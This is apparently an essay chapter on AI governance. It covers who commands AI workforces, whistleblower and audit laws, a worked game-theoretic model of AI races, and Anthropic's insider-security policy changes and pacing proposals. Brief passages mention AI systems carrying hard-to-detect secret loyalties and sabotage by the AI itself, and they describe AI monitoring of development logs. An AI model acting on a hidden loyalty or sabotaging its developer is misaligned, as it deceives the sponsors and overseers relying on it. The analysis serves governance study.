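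AI staff would also change the problem that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. A board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout if the AI systems took instructions from the board. If they took instructions from the chief executive, the board would be worse off than OpenAI's was. A sponsor should therefore settle who can give the AI workforce orders, and who can change that arrangement, before the workforce exists.

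### What the law requires

Whistleblowers and auditors can reveal problems that a board doesn't see, and two American states now give them some legal backing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In Illinois, SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

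These laws serve the public, and a sponsor may need more protection than they provide. An engineer who discovers that the developer's leaders are ignoring instructions from a sponsor, such as a foundation or a foreign government, has not necessarily found a catastrophic danger or a crime. The sponsor could write its own protected reporting channel into the contract to cover such cases.

Leaders can also make silence a condition of leaving on good terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and retreated only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. Automation creates a more basic difficulty. If AI systems do the work and report only to the chief executive, there may be nobody else who knows enough to blow the whistle.

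Auditors can find problems without anyone speaking up, but they need access, and their independence depends on who pays them. If the leaders choose the auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. A sponsor would do better to appoint the auditor itself and receive the report directly. A narrow secret loyalty would still be technically difficult to find, and the leaders could add one during the long gap between annual audits.

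### Whose interests count

All these measures help a sponsor get what it wants, which is good for everyone else only if the sponsor wants something good. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever this does to others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system does this but also makes politics more polarised, and Mark keeps using it anyway.

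Mark has no agency problem, because the system does exactly what he asked. A tyrant whose developers were perfectly loyal wouldn't have one either. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these could be different parties. Bostrom's first problem arises when they are, but solving it achieves only direct alignment. For social alignment, Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and other outside pressures, since an operator may have no reason to care about harm to others.

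Bostrom's definition allows the sponsor to be all of humanity, which would in principle make the two standards the same. But humanity cannot sign a contract or dismiss a chief executive, so someone has to act for it, such as a government, a nonprofit board or a few trustees, and this adds another agent to the chain.

Bostrom has since suggested a way to include more people without waiting for a world government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence, with shares open to buyers around the world. The companies would answer to their shareholders through ordinary corporate law and to the host government through regulation. People with no savings would get little from this directly, and even those who could buy shares might get no say. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, together have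 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares they buy. They can share in the company's profits, but seven founders and a handful of trustees choose its directors.

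## Keeping safeguards in place when projects compete

Strong safeguards take time and staff. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected one of its security standards to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. A sponsor with no rivals can accept this and finish later. On page 128, Bostrom warns about sponsors who feel they cannot, because the budget is tight or the project seems to be in a close race. A bigger budget would help a project that is short of money, but it would help less in a race, because rivals might raise just as much.

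### A model of the race

Bostrom had already helped to build a mathematical model of such a race, with Armstrong and Shulman. *Racing to the Precipice*, their paper on the model, came out as an Oxford technical report in October 2013, the year before *Superintelligence*, and a journal version followed in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

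The value of μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the least capable to the most capable, but if μ is 10, it gains little by comparison.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

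Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. What happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε?

Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se, and the expected gain is εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

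se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

This holds when μ is below en. If μ is en or more, cutting never pays and every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team that starts from total safety and cuts 0.01 gains 0.01 from being more likely to win and loses only 0.005 from being more likely to cause a disaster. Both teams keep cutting until s is 0.5, where the gain has also shrunk to 0.005 because winning with a dangerous system is worth less. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team succeeds a quarter of the time. Both would prefer to stay at total safety, where each would succeed half the time, but neither can trust the other to stay there.

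Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
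| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why information raises the risk

Teams do worse when they know more. If two teams with full enmity each know their own capability, x, each chooses a safety level of s = x/2. The most capable team possible chooses 0.5, the same level it chose without this knowledge, and every weaker team chooses less. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by making a win more dangerous. When weak teams take that risk, the scores move closer together, and stronger teams have to cut their own precautions to stay ahead. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67 per cent.

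If every team's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own level more than Δ lower, so it would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, it receives s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.2 ahead sets a safety level of only 0.2. Two teams are on average a third apart, but the top two of five are only a sixth apart, so going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent.

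In the model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams. Public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

The effect of information on risk depends on the race. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, information raises the risk from zero to 42 or 56 per cent. With five fully hostile teams, it adds only three percentage points. Going from two fully hostile teams to five, all without information, adds 30 points, and halving the enmity between five teams without information removes 20. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what teams know, and suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. However, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, more teams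 can reduce the risk, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

### Where the sponsor fits in

The model treats each team as a single actor, with no separate sponsor, chief executive or Dr. Eason, and s covers every kind of precaution. The mathematics therefore shows how a race could lead teams to cut precautions in general. Bostrom argues separately, in prose, that they would cut background checks or audits. This is a natural extension of the model, since checking staff takes time like any other precaution.

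A sponsor could make a race more dangerous by leaving the choice of speed to someone who cares more about winning, even if nobody disobeys an instruction. A small change to the model shows how, though Armstrong and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose that the sponsors have an enmity of 0.5, but their chief executives badly want the credit for winning and have an enmity of 1. If μ is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, the risk with five teams would be 60 per cent if the sponsors ran them and 80 per cent if the executives did. With two teams, the risk would rise from zero to 50 per cent.

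The percentages depend on invented values of μ and e and assume that teams know exactly how much danger each cut adds, so they are not forecasts. A team that underestimates the danger would cut further.

### What later models add

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the one-time choice about safety with a race over many rounds. Unsafe teams work faster and avoid the cost of precautions but risk a disaster. Some teams are always safe, some are never safe, and some start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Strategies that do well spread as teams imitate them.

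When the prize is close, teams as a group do better if they all work safely, provided the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/v, where v is the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one. But safety spreads only if that probability is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, teams cut corners even though they would all be better off if nobody did. At a disaster probability of 75 per cent, unsafe teams made up 81 per cent of the population in the long run, while at 90 per cent they almost disappeared. Having more teams widens the range in which corner-cutting wins.

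These results support Armstrong and colleagues on crowded races. They also give a reason to leave developers alone below the lower threshold, where, for the teams, the extra speed is worth the risk. But the model includes only the racers' payoffs, and a government would also have to consider everyone else's.

Han and colleagues complicate the earlier result about information. They find that when the prize is distant, unsafe work becomes rarer as the chance of discovering it rises, and teams that copy their rivals' behaviour help keep the race safe even if monitoring is weak. These findings concern information about what rivals are doing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues studied information about how capable rivals are. A sponsor could therefore want inspectors to reveal whether a rival vets its staff but keep the rival's technical progress secret.

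In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that rivals may compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. The claim that ignorance is always safest therefore seems to depend on the details of the 2013 model. The claim that close races are dangerous is better supported.

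### Anthropic's change to its insider standard

Anthropic's safety policy is a rare visible example of a developer rewriting a rule about insiders. Its ASL-3 security standard, meant for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, was supposed to make the weights hard for most attackers to steal. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to address most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it widened that exclusion on 14 May 2025.

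| Version | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Covers most insiders, but not highly sophisticated ones working for a state |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Excludes anyone compromised by a state, and anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Recommends that all frontier developers guard even against insiders with the most access once AI can automate research; Anthropic itself plans extensive monitoring |

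The May version calls an insider with such access "sophisticated", whatever their skill, so a clumsy engineer with the right login would fall outside the standard. Dr. Eason probably would too. His crime was tampering and the standard is about theft, but access that lets someone steal can often let them tamper as well.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a "minor revision". It argues that the main weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing it. It also argues that few employees could steal the weights, so they add little risk. For models able to automate an entry-level researcher's work, the company worries mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

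The reasoning about weapons is plausible, though one thief could sell copies to many buyers. The reasoning about research is weaker, because a stolen model could speed up a less careful rival. Excluding well-placed employees also leaves a gap in the defence against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the company lowered the standard to meet a launch date, but isn't enough to show whether it did. Anthropic did not give competition as a reason for the change. It also did not invoke an existing clause in the policy that would have let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

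Competition became an explicit reason for changing the policy in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole document. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, then, Anthropic changed the policy because of competition it expected, not because of a particular rival's move.

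The new policy recommends controls on every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate the work of top research teams or dramatically speeds up progress. These controls should also cover unauthorised changes to models, so they address both Eason and a disloyal chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It plans instead to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for this. In November 2026 the company said in an amended securities filing that it had already met the policy's capability threshold, based on the progress it expected.

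The Armstrong model can be used to partly test the argument against acting alone. Suppose there are two ignorant teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and one commits to total safety and the other believes it. The second team's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The second team then wins two times in three, and the overall risk falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. With five teams, the other four go on racing one another, the risk falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent, and the careful team almost never wins. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger in a crowded race, even though its pledge would not raise the risk in either example. The model leaves out the other half of Anthropic's case, which is the safety research that a careful leader might do.

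The pledge is also hard to keep. In the two-team example, the careful team succeeds a third of the time, but it could raise this to 41 per cent by secretly matching its rival's lower safety. A rival would have good reason to believe the pledge only if an outsider could check it.

Anthropic has kept some conditional commitments. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are being careful, it will match their care. The second commitment resembles copying a rival's behaviour, a strategy that Han and colleagues found useful in long races but too weak in short ones. The current race seems short, since Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate top research teams' work, or dramatically accelerate it in some other way, as soon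 as early 2027. A developer might also find that neither commitment applies if it is unsure how far ahead it is or how careful its rivals are.

The company requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report when the argument that rivals pose similar risks plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This gives both bodies a say when competition is most likely to influence the company's leaders.

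GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments a company would not keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving an Anthropic insider's personal views, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. A sponsor would therefore have been wrong to treat the earlier policy as a firm promise.

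### Shorter safety tests

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before the launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals.

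OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. A later result from Anthropic, a competitor, shows that this defence should be taken seriously. Anthropic built an automated system to search for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. But automated tests for one known danger may still miss a danger nobody thought to test for, and extra weeks give people a chance to notice it.

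These reports fit Bostrom's warning, and the accounts of people inside OpenAI make competition a likely cause, but they do not show how much of the change competition explains. Better tools, commercial demand and impatient managers could shorten testing even in a company with no close rival. The tests were also meant to find dangerous behaviour in models, so shorter testing is weak evidence that OpenAI checked its staff less carefully.

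Anthropic is more direct about the tension in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where it writes that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and that publishing them helps to get the work done. It also credits its policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards, so racing developers evidently do not give up safeguards altogether. The sponsor worries that they will add the easier ones and postpone those that slow research most. Anthropic has prototyped research under extreme security to measure how much productivity falls, but it doubts that fully isolated networks are feasible within the next year or two.

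### Proposals to slow everyone down

If each developer cuts safeguards because it expects the others to, a rule that binds all of them could help where separate promises fail. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic also supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing, partly to give safety and security time to catch up with capabilities.

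Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

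The wait would reduce what a developer gains by skipping a safeguard. If an audit takes six weeks and every developer must wait 60 days, the audit adds no delay. But a developer could spend the 60 days preparing its next training run, so the law would have to specify which checks must happen during the wait. Evaluators inside the companies could watch for this. They would also learn a great deal about each company's capabilities, and the Armstrong model gives some reason to keep that information from the company's rivals.

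A national law would not bind developers in other countries, and if they kept racing, the companies under the law would feel the same pressure as before. This is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort in their letter. Countries would need a way to check one another's compliance, because a secret breach would give a bigger advantage once everyone else had slowed down.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing the industry of shaping the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because the executives who supported the September call run leading AI companies, and a rule that slows everyone equally could help preserve their lead. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. However, Amodei's proposals target frontier developers,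 and Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller ones.

A self-interested proposal can still reduce risk, and in the model every team would gain from an enforceable rule. One could tell whom the proposal favoured by looking at who chose and paid the evaluators, whether a newcomer could overtake a leader during the wait, and whether the government could block a leading company's training run as easily as a challenger's. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on evaluators' funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026. For 15 January 2027, it has promised either a proposal on the pace of development or an explanation of why it decided against one.
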